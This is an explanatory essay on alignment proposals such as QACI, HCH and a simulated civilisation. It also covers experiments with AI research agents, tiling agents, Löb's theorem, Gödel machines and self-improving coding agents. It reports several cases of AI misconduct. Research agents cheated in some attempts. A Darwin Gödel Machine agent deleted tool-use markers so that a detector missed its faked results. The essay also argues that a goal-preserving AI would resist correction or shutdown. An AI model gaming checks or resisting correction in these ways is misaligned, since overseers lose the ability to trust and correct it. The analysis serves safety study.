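In QACI, the same person starts each session in the same week, so the work doesn't have to wait for later generations. QACI resembles HCH ("humans consulting HCH"), an older idea of Christiano's with a recursive definition. A person receives a question and has a fixed time, perhaps a day, to answer it. They can put smaller questions to copies of themselves, who have the same time limit and can consult copies of their own. HCH is the first person's final answer. If everyone above the bottom level consults ten copies and the tree goes six levels below the first person, it contains 1,111,111 people.

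A chain like QACI's loses whatever the person can't pass on in notes. The limit is reading time rather than storage. A gigabyte holds about 170 million words, but somebody who reads 250 words a minute for eight hours a day would need almost four years to get through them. If they spend one day of their week reading, they can take in about 120,000 words, or one long book. They can look up more if they know what to look for. Researchers normally spend years developing a feel for which approaches tend to fail, and a book could convey very little of that.

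In HCH, by contrast, no one has an overview of the whole problem. Someone at the bottom of the tree may answer a small question correctly without realising that the question rests on a mistake higher up. The person at the top has to rely on summaries of summaries.

In return, these designs keep people's values fairly stable. Each session begins with the same brain in the same state, and only the notes and answers change, so nobody grows old, gains power or raises children with other ideas. The protection is incomplete, because an argument that misleads the person once will probably mislead them every time they read it.

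### A million steps

Long chains also give small risks many opportunities. Suppose each session has a one-in-a-million chance of a failure that ruins the result. Over a million sessions, the chance of at least one such failure is

1 − (1 − 10^-6)^1,000,000 ≈ 63%.

A million one-week sessions would amount to about 19,000 years of work, so QACI might not need that many, though the HCH tree above has more than a million people. A plausible wrong answer is much more dangerous than a garbled one, which later copies can ignore.

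Leake's idea of giving each step to several copies could help here too, if the copies vote. With three copies whose mistakes are independent, the chance that at least two are wrong on a given step is about 3 × (10^-6)^2, or three in a trillion. Over a million steps, voting would reduce the risk of at least one wrong result from 63% to about three in a million.

But suppose one in ten of a copy's mistakes comes from something all the copies share, such as a false belief the person held before the first session. In those cases the copies vote unanimously for the wrong answer, and adding more voters doesn't help.

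| Copies voting at each step | No shared mistakes | 1% of mistakes shared | 10% of mistakes shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63% | 63% | 63% |
| 3 | 0.0003% | 1.0% | 9.5% |
| 1,001 | practically 0% | 1.0% | 9.5% |

Copies of one person probably share far more than 10% of their mistakes. Different people would share fewer, though they may still share some from having learned from the same books. Voting also requires comparable answers. Two good researchers won't write the same notes after a week's work, so somebody has to judge whether they agree, and that person can also be wrong.

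Bowkis and colleagues describe a similar problem with adding up evidence. Suppose people start with even odds that a new AI is scheming, meaning that it secretly pursues a goal of its own. Ten papers each suggest that it isn't, and each alone would make the odds two to one in the AI's favour. If the papers are independent, the combined odds are 1,024 to 1, so the chance that the AI is scheming is about one in a thousand. If all ten rest on one piece of evidence, the odds are still only two to one, and the chance is one in three. Even if each paper is sound, people can combine them wrongly.

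### What can happen to a civilisation

A large society should be better at catching shared mistakes, because people with different upbringings notice different things and members of rival schools of thought like to prove each other wrong. But the society also has time to change in ways that a person alone in a room for a week does not.

Ten thousand years is about 400 generations. If each generation kept 99% of its parents' priorities and replaced the rest at random, about 87% of the founders' priorities would remain after 14 generations and less than 2% after 400. Real values probably don't fade so steadily, since nearly everyone dislikes pain and most parents love their children. Some changes would also be improvements. The descendants might look back on the founders' treatment of animals much as we look back on slavery. An applicant who wants the founders' opinions should hope for a quick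 answer, while one who trusts long reflection should allow more time. Neither applicant could reliably tell moral progress from drift by looking at the result.

Institutions change too. The founders might set up an institute to study alignment and build the output vessel, but after a thousand years its members could be preserving the ceremony of the metal flag and discouraging questions instead of doing research. The members would also have to persuade everyone else that the world is a simulation and that people outside it need help. The starless sky and the lack of human fossils would support this claim, but many sensible people might still take it for a religion.

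People who did believe it would have a strong reason not to send the message, since their world ends when the computer finds the output flag. The applicant could promise in the sealed letter to keep the simulation running, but nobody inside could check. The civilisation might delay forever, or send an AI designed to put the civilisation's interests first.

Somebody else might also take control of the society. Suppose each century carries a 1% chance that the society collapses for good, or falls to a group or an AI that would send its own message. The original project has a 95% chance of surviving for 500 years, but only a 37% chance of surviving for 10,000. If the risk is 5% a century, the figures are 77% and 0.6%.

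The freedom to delay AGI is less valuable than it sounds, because once the civilisation has fast computers, it has to stop every careless or ambitious person from using them to build an AGI. It therefore needs its own version of the ban that a pivotal act would impose on us. It could do without fast computers, but then it couldn't test its ideas on weak AIs.

### What the check-in signal would catch

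Morphism's defence against these failures is the check-in signal, which stops the simulation if too little radio leaves the atmosphere over a hundred years, but it would catch very few of them.

| What happens | The radio signal | What the computer does |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone dies in year 300 | Stops | Returns an error around year 400 |
| People lose interest in alignment | Continues | Keeps running |
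| A dictator seizes the institute | Continues | Accepts the dictator's message |
| An unaligned AI kills everyone and keeps a transmitter on | Continues | Accepts the AI's message |
| A healthy society replaces radio with cables | May become too weak | Stops a good run |

The founders could easily prevent the last of these by building a dedicated beacon. They could also add a digital signature to show who is transmitting. Only the holder of a secret key can produce the signature, but anyone can check it. This would exclude a new species that didn't have the key, but not a dictator who found it in the institute's archive. The founders could split the key among ten towns so that signing requires any seven of them, but a superintelligence might steal seven pieces or persuade people to hand them over. Even a genuine signature shows only who holds the key, and the holders' aims may have changed.

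With Mayer's computer, the applicant could do much better by pausing the run and inspecting the simulation. Checking once every simulated century would produce only a hundred reports over ten thousand years. Copying a newspaper out of the simulation leaves no trace inside it, so an AI that wanted to deceive the applicant would have to fake every newspaper all the time. In the real-life version, nobody would be there to read the newspapers, and the designers would have to define a healthy civilisation mathematically in advance.

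### Choosing the founders

The best argument for starting a new civilisation is that somebody can choose its founders, whereas our world depends on whoever happens to run its AI companies. The vessel could carry people who cooperate well, admit mistakes and already take the danger seriously. They could write its constitution and teach its first children without worrying about a rival laboratory.

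But their children would not have been selected. By the time the population reached 8 million, it would probably contain the usual proportion of reckless and power-hungry people. Good founders would have the most direct influence in the first few generations, when there would be hardly any computing power to misuse. After that, the plan would depend on whether the founders' institutions lasted.

The objection is that a few hundred chosen people would speak for everyone. If the organisers picked alignment researchers and their friends, most of humanity's religions and ways of life might have no representative. A lottery would be fairer but wouldn't entirely solve this. A group of 8 million people is about 0.1% of humanity, and a random draw of 500 people would miss it 61% of the time. A draw of 5,000 would miss it less than 1% of the time, but the people drawn would disagree about a great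 deal and mostly know nothing about AI.

Some philosophers would look for principles that everyone could accept as the result of a fair process, rather than for one correct set of values. Großmann points out that somebody then has to define a fair process. This may be manageable in the exercise, because the message could contain an AI that prevents unaligned AGI and leaves everything else to living people. In the real-life version, the founders' descendants would decide the goal of a singleton that nobody could oppose.

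### AI agents that do alignment research

Nobody can test CCS, but some experiments now use a somewhat similar arrangement, in which copies of one AI work in short sessions and pass on notes. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) asked five agents running on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.8 to fix ten faults in a smaller model, one at a time. The faults included deception, flattery and giving in to prompts designed to get round safety training.

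Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method, trained the small model for about 30 minutes on one chip and saw its score on three to five tests. It repeated this for up to 48 hours. Each attempt was a new session, linked to the earlier ones by a memory file. All five agents posted their results on a shared forum.

For all ten faults, the leading method also improved the score on a test the agents had never seen, and the gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger. Chen and colleagues also paid 28 people with experience in AI safety to propose methods, giving each up to eight hours. The participants' ideas covered seven of the faults, and on each of these the agents scored higher than the best human idea, after 6.4 hours on average. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison wasn't quite fair, because the participants couldn't revise their ideas after seeing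 a result, while the agents' score was the best of about 150.

The agents' methods were much less varied than their number suggests. On flattery, 98% of the proposals used the same basic approach, which came from the dominant literature. A vote among such agents would mostly show what the literature already favours. On two faults, though, the agents switched when another approach scored better. Sharing results seemed to help. When Chen and colleagues removed the forum, the agents closed 17.1% of the gap to a perfect score instead of 23.3%, although this comparison rests on single runs.

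Monitors found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In most of these cases, the agent resubmitted an unchanged model to try to get a higher score by chance. None of the cheats became a reported method, but the rate is 24,000 times the one-in-a-million failure rate assumed above.

These agents always had a score to improve. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested agents on questions without one. They gave an agent running on the same model the central question from each of two unpublished papers, with six days to work and $3,000 to spend on model use. The agents did all the engineering without help, including hundreds of experiments. Researchers who had written the original papers gave the agents' papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

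Kirgis and colleagues doubt that more time would have changed this. Both agents gave up their most ambitious ideas within ten hours, based on small tests, and finished with more than half the money unspent. AI reviewers found many of the faults the human graders later found, but the agents responded by adding caveats instead of starting again. The agents also acknowledged their instructions about how long to explore, but stopped following them later in the run. A different model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed in many of the same ways on one of the questions, though it spent all its money in just over two days.

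Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had done the work. Some of the team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. Even so, the experiment gives reason to doubt any plan that relies mainly on extra time, because extra time does little to help researchers who can't recognise a dead end. A civilisation has some protection against getting stuck in this way, since younger people can abandon ideas that their teachers spent a lifetime on.

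The most recent evidence is mixed. Chen and colleagues found that agents did no better when they started from a human researcher's idea. *Aligning Autoresearch* (October 2026) found that people still play a crucial part in coming up with ideas when agents create new tests. These findings are compatible if human judgement matters most before anyone has settled how to measure success, which is the stage at which the founders of CCS would start.

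### Handing the problem to somebody else

Carlsmith thinks people should try to automate alignment research anyway. His target is an "alignment MVP" (minimum viable product), an AI that safely does the work at least as well as the best human experts. Building one should be no harder than building an aligned superintelligence, and he thinks it is probably much easier. The attempt could fail because people can't tell good research from bad, because the AIs sabotage their work or hold back their best ideas, or because the project doesn't get enough time, money or staff. He hopes AIs can start with experiments and proofs, which people know how to check, and use them to develop better ways of checking conceptual work.

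He also notes that enhanced humans might have human-like values by default, whereas people would have to learn how to give such values to an AI. This is probably the strongest argument for simulating people instead of training artificial researchers, although it gets weaker with every century the simulation runs.

The alignment researcher John Wentworth objects to delegating the problem at all in *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?* (johnswentworth, 2023). The post opens with a comedy sketch in which a client asks an expert for seven red lines, all perpendicular to each other, some in green ink and some in transparent ink. The expert can't make the client understand why this is impossible. Wentworth thinks people who ask an AI for alignment research without understanding the problem will be like the client. They may ask for the wrong thing, then accept something that only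 looks right.

A commenter replied that this argument would also imply that people can't successfully pay others to do intellectual work, which they do all the time. Checking an answer is often easier than finding it, as with a sudoku, but whether this holds for an AI design depends on what tests the buyer has.

The founders of CCS would remember our world and know what we were trying to ask, so they would be in a better position than an AI that had to guess what its client meant. But their distant descendants would have only the records, and would be writing for an applicant who understood far less than they did.

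Bowkis and colleagues give another reason to expect more trouble from AI researchers than from human ones. Developers train AIs partly on whether people approve of their work, so the mistakes that remain will tend to be ones people don't notice. Those mistakes could produce a convincing but false case for safety even if none of the AIs is trying to deceive anyone. Human researchers also learn to please reviewers, but developers directly adjust an AI's network to make approval more likely.

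Companies are delegating a growing share of the work regardless. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, cites Anthropic's estimate that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic's automated monitors flag about 100,000 records of AI activity a week, and people read about 50 of them. People still set the overall direction and decide whether to release a model.

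Pistillo and colleagues warn of a "misalignment cycle", in which a misaligned AI influences the training of a more capable successor, which inherits the misalignment. A civilisation's values might take centuries to drift this way, but AI companies release new models every few months.

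## Designing an AI that keeps its goal as it improves itself

Suppose the civilisation solves alignment and sends back the code for its AI. The first version may pursue exactly the right goal, but it is meant to improve itself, and the version that performs the pivotal act may come a thousand rewrites later. So the civilisation has to send both an AI that has the intended goal and a way for each version to be confident that the next will have it too.

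Confidence that each rewrite will preserve the AI's goal has to be very high. For a thousand rewrites to have a 99% chance of leaving the goal intact, each can have only about a one in 100,000 chance of damaging it. Much of the theory is therefore about proving mathematically that a rewrite preserves the goal.

### Why an agent would keep its goal

An agent that chooses actions by their expected results will use its current goal to judge a proposed change to that goal. Suppose an AI's goal is to prevent malaria, and somebody offers to change that goal to winning at chess. The changed AI would win a lot of games but prevent very little malaria, so the present AI has a reason to refuse.

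There are exceptions. An AI whose goal is to eradicate malaria might well agree to have that goal replaced with playing chess if a billionaire promised to eradicate malaria in return. But in most situations an agent can do more for its goal by continuing to pursue it.

By the same argument, an AI whose makers got its goal wrong, even slightly, has a reason to keep that goal and to stop them from correcting it.

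An AI that wants to keep its goal may still fail to do so when it designs a smarter successor. It faces much the same problem as its own designers did. It has to specify what the successor should pursue, then make sure the successor pursues it. The AI may be better at this than its designers were, but the successor will also be harder to understand.

The AI may knowingly risk corrupting its goal. Suppose it has a 50% chance of beating its rivals as it is. An upgrade would raise this to 90%, but with a 10% chance of corrupting its goal. The AI should accept, because the upgrade raises its chance of winning with the right goal from 50% to 81%. But after ten upgrades with the same risk, the chance that its goal is still intact is only 35%.

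The argument also depends on the AI having a single goal to preserve. A real system might behave scrupulously when it writes medical advice but ruthlessly when it trades shares. If it rewrites itself to be more consistent, nobody can predict which tendency it will keep.

### The Gödel machine

The classic design for an AI that improves itself safely is the Gödel machine, which rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite will help. Schmidhuber named it in *Gödel Machines* (2003) after the logician Kurt Gödel, whose work on statements that refer to themselves inspired the design.

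1. The machine starts with a program for acting in the world, a program that searches for proofs, and a list of axioms. The axioms describe its hardware, its own software, what its makers know about the environment, and its utility function u.
2. The search program generates possible replacements for the machine's software, along with attempted proofs that they would be improvements.
3. It looks for a proof that

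   u(switch now) > u(keep searching).

4. When it finds one, the machine runs the replacement, which may overwrite any of its software, including the search program.

The right-hand side of the inequality accounts for everything the machine might find later, so making a proven switch is better than waiting for another. Schmidhuber therefore calls the switch globally optimal, provided the axioms are consistent.

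The machine doesn't have to calculate either utility exactly. If a rewrite would make part of the proof search twice as fast and takes almost no time to install, the machine may be able to prove that it is worthwhile without predicting its total future utility. In another of Schmidhuber's examples, it is 8 pm, the machine's fridge is empty and the shops close at 8.30. The machine can prove that it should leave now and plan the details of its route later.

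The machine can also change its utility function, but only if it proves that the new one is better according to the old one. This turns the argument about malaria and chess into a rule. The rule protects the machine's goal but not its intelligence. If repeating one simple action forever earns the most reward, the machine may delete its proof search and become stupid.

The rule also doesn't make the original goal a good one. One of Schmidhuber's sample axioms adds 3 to the total reward whenever two particular bits of input are both 1. Suppose a hospital connects those bits to a sensor that detects when a patient has recovered. A machine that could tamper with the sensor might prove that tampering yields more reward than treating patients, and it would then keep its original goal through every rewrite.

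A Gödel machine also has to ignore any improvement whose benefit it can't prove. Gödel showed that every consistent system of axioms strong enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, so this limitation would remain even with unlimited computing. On a real computer, the machine would also miss improvements whose proofs take too long to find.

### Löb's theorem

A more serious difficulty arises when an agent has to trust a successor's proofs. It comes from a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Let T be a formal system, which is a set of axioms with rules for drawing conclusions, and suppose it includes ordinary arithmetic. Then for any statement P:

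If T proves "if T proves P, then P", then T proves P.

People who use a formal system T normally believe that whatever it proves is true. By Löb's theorem, T can prove "if T proves P, then P is true" only when it can already prove P. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is the case where P is "0 = 1". If T could prove that it never proves 0 = 1, it would also prove 0 = 1, so if T is consistent, it cannot prove its own consistency.

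The proof of Löb's theorem uses a sentence L that refers to itself. L amounts to "if T proves L, then P".

1. Suppose T proves L. Then T proves "if T proves L, then P".
2. T can also verify its own proof of L, so it proves "T proves L". Combining this with step 1, T proves P.
3. T can carry out steps 1 and 2 itself, so it proves "if T proves L, then T proves P".
4. By assumption, T proves "if T proves P, then P". With step 3, this gives "if T proves L, then P", which is L.
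5. So T really does prove L, and by steps 1 and 2 it proves P.

In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013) found that this theorem was an obstacle when they tried to describe agents that would approve of building very similar agents. They called such agents "tiling" because the design repeats from one generation to the next, like tiles on a floor.

1. An AI performs an action only if it can prove in T that the action is safe.
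2. It considers building a successor that follows the same rule and uses the same T, but searches faster and will find plans that the AI can't foresee.
3. Building the successor is itself an action, so the AI first has to prove in T that everything the successor does will be safe.
4. By reading the successor's code, the AI can prove that the successor will do only what T proves to be safe.
5. It still has to get from "T proves that this action is safe" to "this action is safe", for every action the successor might choose.
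6. If T could prove that step for every action, then by Löb's theorem T would prove that every action is safe, including the dangerous ones.

So the AI can't approve the successor, even though the successor follows exactly the same rule as the AI.

The agent's caution is a problem because the safe designs it rejects include a faster copy of itself. Rejecting only a few eccentric designs would be fine. Limited memory doesn't remove the problem, because logicians have found a version of Löb's theorem that applies to proofs of limited length.

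The Gödel machine has the same problem with any rewrite whose value depends on proofs the machine will find afterwards. Schmidhuber's optimality theorem assumes that the axioms are consistent. People studying the machine from outside can reasonably assume this, but the machine can't prove it from those axioms.

### Three generations

An agent can trust a successor that reasons in a weaker system. Peano arithmetic (PA) is the standard set of axioms for whole numbers. PA+1 adds to PA the assumption that whatever PA proves about numbers is true, and PA+2 extends PA+1 in the same way.

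Suppose the first AI reasons in PA+2. It can approve a second AI that acts on proofs in PA+1, because its axioms include the assumption that those proofs are reliable. The second AI can approve a third that uses PA. The third can't approve a successor that uses PA, though it could approve one that uses a weaker system.

This weakening can matter in practice. For example, each AI might have a shutdown program. The operators enter a whole number, the program generates a Goodstein sequence from it, and the AI switches off when the sequence reaches zero. A Goodstein sequence is a list of numbers that can grow enormously before it falls. Mathematicians have proved that every Goodstein sequence reaches zero, but PA is too weak to prove this.

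| Generation | Reasons in | Can approve a successor that uses | Can prove that the shutdown program always finishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | PA+2 | PA+1 | Yes |
| 2 | PA+1 | PA | Yes |
| 3 | PA | Only something weaker than PA | No |

The third AI might be far faster than the first, but it can no longer prove that its own off switch works. A designer could start at PA+1,000 to allow more rewrites, but would have to choose the number in advance. Each generation would still be able to prove less than its parent. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found technical ways to avoid the obstacle, but didn't think these fully explained how an agent can rationally trust itself.

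### Trust without certainty

People trust their own reasoning without proving that it is consistent, so perhaps an AI could do the same by using probabilities. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) credit Stuart Armstrong with observing in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not carry over to probabilistic reasoning. This removes the obstacle posed by the theorem but doesn't by itself show that an agent will trust its successor.

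Self-reference also causes problems for probabilities. An AI that knows its own probabilities exactly cannot consistently assign one to the sentence "the AI gives this sentence a probability below 50%". If it gives the sentence 40%, the sentence is true and the AI should be certain of it. If it gives 60%, the sentence is false and the AI should reject it. Christiano, Yudkowsky and two colleagues found a solution in 2013, known as probabilistic reflection. The AI gives the sentence exactly 50% but knows its own probabilities only to within a tiny margin, so it can never tell whether this one is below 50%. This avoids the contradiction, but no computer could carry out the method.

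Logical induction, which Scott Garrabrant and colleagues developed in 2016, is a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved them. A computer can run it, at least in principle. For example, it might give a 10% chance that a distant digit of pi is a 7, then revise that figure once it has calculated the digit. Beliefs usually count as rational if no bookmaker could offer a set of bets that is certain to take the believer's money. Garrabrant and colleagues require only that no bookmaker can do this easily, because a bookmaker with enough time to calculate the digit will always win.

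Demski and colleagues define tiling in terms of trust. An agent trusts a later version of itself if it wouldn't modify that version given the chance. A property such as honesty tiles if the agent never has a reason to remove it. They also point out that a property usually can't tile alone. For example, if the argument that an AI will stay honest depends on its patience, the AI has to stay patient too.

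The way an agent makes decisions can also give it a reason to rewrite itself. Suppose a perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads, it asks the agent for $10. On tails, it pays the agent $100, but only if the agent would have paid on heads. An agent that looks only at its present situation will refuse to pay once the coin has landed heads. Before the toss, though, being the sort of agent that pays is worth

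½ × $100 − ½ × $10 = $45,

so the agent would want to rewrite itself. Updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, avoids this by choosing the action that the agent would have wanted to commit to in advance.

Demski and colleagues prove several results about agents that use UDT. The simplest concerns an agent that uses one enormous calculation to choose its response to every possible situation. They assume that what happens to an agent depends only on its behaviour, not on how it thinks, which excludes the billionaire who pays an AI to change its goal. The agent could then match the behaviour of any plan that includes self-modification without modifying itself, so self-modification can't be strictly better.

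They consider this unsatisfying, because no real agent could plan its whole life at once. A powerful AI also has to trust successors whose actions it can't predict, just as a weak chess player can't predict a grandmaster's moves. Their most realistic theorem therefore covers an agent that decides one situation at a time and knows how it will make later decisions, but not what it will decide.

This theorem needs much stronger assumptions. One is that the agent can coordinate with itself. Suppose it has to press a green or red button on two occasions, and forgets its first choice before the second. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times, and otherwise nothing. If it thinks there is an 80% chance that it presses red on the other occasion, the expected payoff is $4 for red and $2 for green, so it presses red and may never reach the better result. The theorem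 also assumes that the agent can judge how good its later choice will be as accurately as if it already knew the choice. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you have found it.

Two other assumptions limit how useful the theorem is for CCS: each self-modification can change the agent's response to only one situation, and it always works as the agent intends. A self-improving AI might change millions of responses at once, and the main danger is that some of those changes won't do what it intended. The theorem shows only that the agent has no reason to modify itself under these conditions, not that an agent with a good reason to improve itself will do so without an accident.

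Demski and colleagues call their results sketches and hope that logical induction will help make them more realistic. One problem is that a logical inductor's first beliefs can be almost arbitrary, because it has had little time to compute, so an agent that sticks to what it would have wanted at the start might be committing itself to nonsense. Demski and Martín Soto tried in 2023 to combine UDT with logical induction, but didn't get a tiling theorem. The 2025 paper conjectures some further conditions that might lead to one.

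### What training selects

The theory assumes that an AI has a goal written somewhere in its design. A Gödel machine does, since its makers write the utility function u into its axioms. But the most capable AIs today are neural networks, which have no place where developers can write a goal. Developers train a network by repeatedly adjusting billions of numbers so that its behaviour gets a better score. Very different networks can behave the same way throughout training, so developers can't use the score to distinguish them.

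This is why a formal goal doesn't solve inner alignment. Suppose Leake and Persson finish QACI, and a company wants to train an AI to maximise it. Training needs a score for each attempt, but nobody can calculate a QACI score. The company might instead train the AI on many small mathematical goals whose scores it can calculate, such as finding the shortest route between cities. If the AI learned to pursue whatever formula it received, the company could then give it the formula for QACI.

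But the AI might have learned to do whatever makes the training computer print a high score. During training, this leads to the same behaviour as pursuing the formula. When the AI receives QACI, it tries to work out what a person would have answered if it learned to pursue the formula, but tries to gain control of whatever prints the score if it learned to pursue a high score.

More tests of the same sort don't solve this. If an AI passes 10,000 tests without a mistake, people can be about 95% confident that its failure rate on similar tests is below 0.03%. But no test with a known answer is very similar to a situation where the AI has enough power to take control of the world and is maximising a formula that nobody can evaluate.

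QACI and the real-life version of CCS both assume an AI that faithfully maximises any formula it is given. Researchers have described such AIs on paper, but nobody knows how to build a powerful one or train a network to be one. Without a way to do this, even a perfect definition of the civilisation would have no effect on what an AI does.

The applicant in Mayer's exercise might be able to avoid self-improvement by writing a program that simulates the result of every possible action, scores each result with the formula, and prints the best action. This program would not need training either, because its goal would be written explicitly in the code. It would be far too slow on a real computer, but the applicant has an unlimited one. The civilisation would then need to send only a suitable formula that the computer can evaluate in a finite time. Self-improving code makes more sense if the AI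 has to run on ordinary hardware.

An AI that trains its own successor faces the inner alignment problem again. It can copy itself exactly, and the copy will have the same tendencies, but training a more capable network could produce a different goal. If the AI understands this, it may prefer to keep its network unchanged and improve the software around it.

### Tests instead of proofs

Most current self-improving systems work this way, although their designers chose it because training a large network is expensive. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaced Schmidhuber's proofs with tests. It argues that most changes to an AI cannot be proved beneficial in practice. Even giving a coding agent an extra tool might help one model and confuse another.

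The Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) starts with a coding agent built around a language model whose network never changes. In each round, the system picks an agent from an archive, favouring agents that score well and have produced few new agents. The chosen agent reads records of its test results, proposes an improvement and edits its own code. The edited version joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code.

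After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of the problems on SWE-bench, a test based on real software faults, compared with 20% for the original agent. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The SWE-bench run took about two weeks. The improvements were mostly practical, such as editing single lines instead of whole files, or making several attempts and choosing the best. They also helped when the agent used other models. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the original agent solved 19% of a set of SWE-bench problems and the improved one solved 59.5%.

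The Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) keeps an archive that includes weaker agents, because some of them lead to better ones later. Its best agent on SWE-bench had ancestors that scored worse than their own parents, including those from rounds 4 and 56. A Gödel machine would have needed a proof that such a step was worthwhile. DGM made less progress without the archive.

Tests like these can miss rare faults. On SWE-bench, Zhang and colleagues gave the most promising agents 200 problems. If a rewrite caused a serious fault once in a thousand problems, there would be an 82% chance of not seeing the fault in those 200. The tests also measured only coding ability, so an agent's attitude to its operators could have changed without affecting its score.

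In another experiment, an agent gamed the test. The language model sometimes claimed to have run a tool when it had only written what the result might look like. Zhang and colleagues asked DGM to fix this and scored each agent from 0 to 2. Their detector looked for special markers that the software recorded whenever the model really used a tool. If the markers appeared in the model's own text, the model had faked a result.

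One agent reached 1.67 by making real progress on the problem. Another got a perfect 2 after only two rewrites by removing the markers, despite an instruction not to change them. The detector then found nothing, but the model could still invent results. Zhang and colleagues had hidden the detector's code from the agents, and found that gaming was more common when the agents could see it. A system that kept only the highest-scoring agent would have kept the one that removed the markers.

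### Improving the improver

In a short history of the field, *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes a move from proofs to tests, and then to systems that can edit how they improve themselves. In DGM, a fixed procedure determined how each agent looked for its next improvement. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) made that procedure part of the code the agent could rewrite.

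Their system raised its Polyglot score from 8.4% to 26.7%. Its score for predicting whether conferences had accepted research papers rose from 0 to 71%, though it started at 0 only because its answers were in the wrong format. An existing AI reviewer scored 63%. Its score for designing rewards for a simulated robot rose from 0.060 to 0.372. When the researchers prevented the system from changing its improvement procedure, it reached only 0 on predicting acceptances and 0.213 on designing rewards.

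Some of what the system learned carried over to a different task. It added a lasting memory and a way to track its own performance. Versions developed on the paper and robot tasks were much better than the original at producing agents to grade solutions to maths Olympiad problems. But a version of DGM that people had adapted by hand did nearly as well on the paper and robot tasks, and the differences weren't statistically significant. Zhang and colleagues say they have not yet shown that improvement can accelerate itself or continue without limit.

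*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes several related designs. Gödel Agent changes its own program while running. The Huxley-Gödel Machine chooses which agents to develop partly by how well their descendants perform. Live-SWE-Agent builds and changes its own tools while working on a software problem.

| System | What it can rewrite | How it judges a change | What people keep fixed |
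|---|---|---|---|
| Gödel machine | All its software, including its utility function | Proof that the change is better by the current utility function | The hardware, at first |
| DGM | The agent's code | Tests | The model, the tests and the improvement procedure |
| Hyperagents | The agent's code and the improvement procedure | Tests | The model, the tests and, in the main experiments, the way it chooses parents |

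DGM and Hyperagents keep the goal stable by storing the tests where the agents can't edit them. This is much simpler than a tiling theorem and works well enough for coding problems. But it only keeps the scoring method the same. The agent that removed the markers was scored the same way as the others, and it got the best score by defeating the purpose of the scoring.

### AI research by late 2026

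AI companies have gone beyond rewriting the software around a fixed model, and their AIs now do research that may shape the next model. Anthropic has estimated how much of this work Claude leads, but the estimate doesn't measure whether a new model keeps the goals its developers intended, or whether Claude would know how to ensure that it does.

Recent experiments with research agents suggest that it would be difficult to design an AI that keeps its goal as it improves itself. The agents did much better when they had a score to improve than when they had an open question. Keeping a goal intact while a system becomes far more capable is closer to an open question, since nobody has a test for it that a system couldn't learn to pass even if its goal had changed.

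## Limiting the AI to one task

Even if an AI can keep its goal through a thousand rewrites, the civilisation still has to decide how broad that goal should be. It could send an AI that never stops trying to make the whole future go well, or one that prevents unaligned AGI and then stops. Nick Bostrom calls the first kind a sovereign. An AI that carries out limited jobs for its users is a task AI.

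The message in Mayer's exercise would contain a task AI. The singleton in the real-life version of CCS would be a sovereign, and a mistake in its score might never be corrected.

Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* describes a sovereign as an AI so good that nobody would ever want to stop or redirect it, and says nobody realistically expects to build one on the first attempt. The alternative is a corrigible AI, which lets its operators correct it or switch it off. Arbital's *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI* gives several reasons why a task AI might be safer. It can ask its users what they meant, it works within a limited time and space, and it doesn't need to be as powerful as possible. Its makers also only have to define the job rather than everything that people value, although defining the job is hard too.

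### Two strawberries

Yudkowsky's usual example of a limited job is to put two strawberries on a plate that are identical cell by cell, though not molecule by molecule, and do nothing else drastic. Nobody can copy a strawberry that exactly, so the AI has to be clever enough to invent the technology. The task tests whether its makers can aim the AI at a chosen goal and make it stop once it has finished.

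Some researchers think the example is misleading. An AI that cared about people might refuse an instruction to do nothing else, because about 1.8 people die every second. If the strawberries took a month, it would have to stand by while about 4.7 million people died. It is also unclear what "nothing else" allows, since the atoms for the second strawberry have to come from somewhere and the research would use electricity.

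Arbital's version is closer to a pivotal act because it covers the whole planet. The users ask the AI to paint every car on Earth pink, and they want it to just paint the cars. They don't want it to paint everything that might conceivably be a car, or to use cheap white paint under pink lights. They also don't want machines that keep copying themselves after the cars are painted, or a second AI that paints the cars and then fills the galaxy with pink ones. The AI also mustn't run over anyone standing in front of a car.

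### Why more certainty always pays

Nate Soares explains the problem with a scene from the film *Fantasia*, in which Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron. Suppose the broom scores 1 if the cauldron is full and 0 if it isn't. This goal is less modest than it looks. The broom earns nothing for extra water, but it doesn't know for certain that the cauldron is full, so it maximises its expected score, which is the probability that the cauldron is full.

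Suppose one trip to the well makes the broom 99.9% sure that it has completed its task, a hundred trips make it 99.99% sure, and seizing the town's water supply makes it 99.999% sure. Seizing the water supply raises the expected score by less than 0.001 compared with one trip, but the broom does it anyway because the score includes no penalty for it. If there is a 5% chance that Mickey will stop the broom before it has finished, preventing him from doing so is worth nearly 0.05, about fifty times as much as seizing the water supply.

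Designers could give an AI a score of 1 if nobody builds an unaligned AGI in the next fifty years. A treaty with inspections might make this 90% likely. Constant surveillance of everyone who can program might make it 99% likely. Killing everyone would give the AI an even higher expected score, because nobody would be left to build an AGI.

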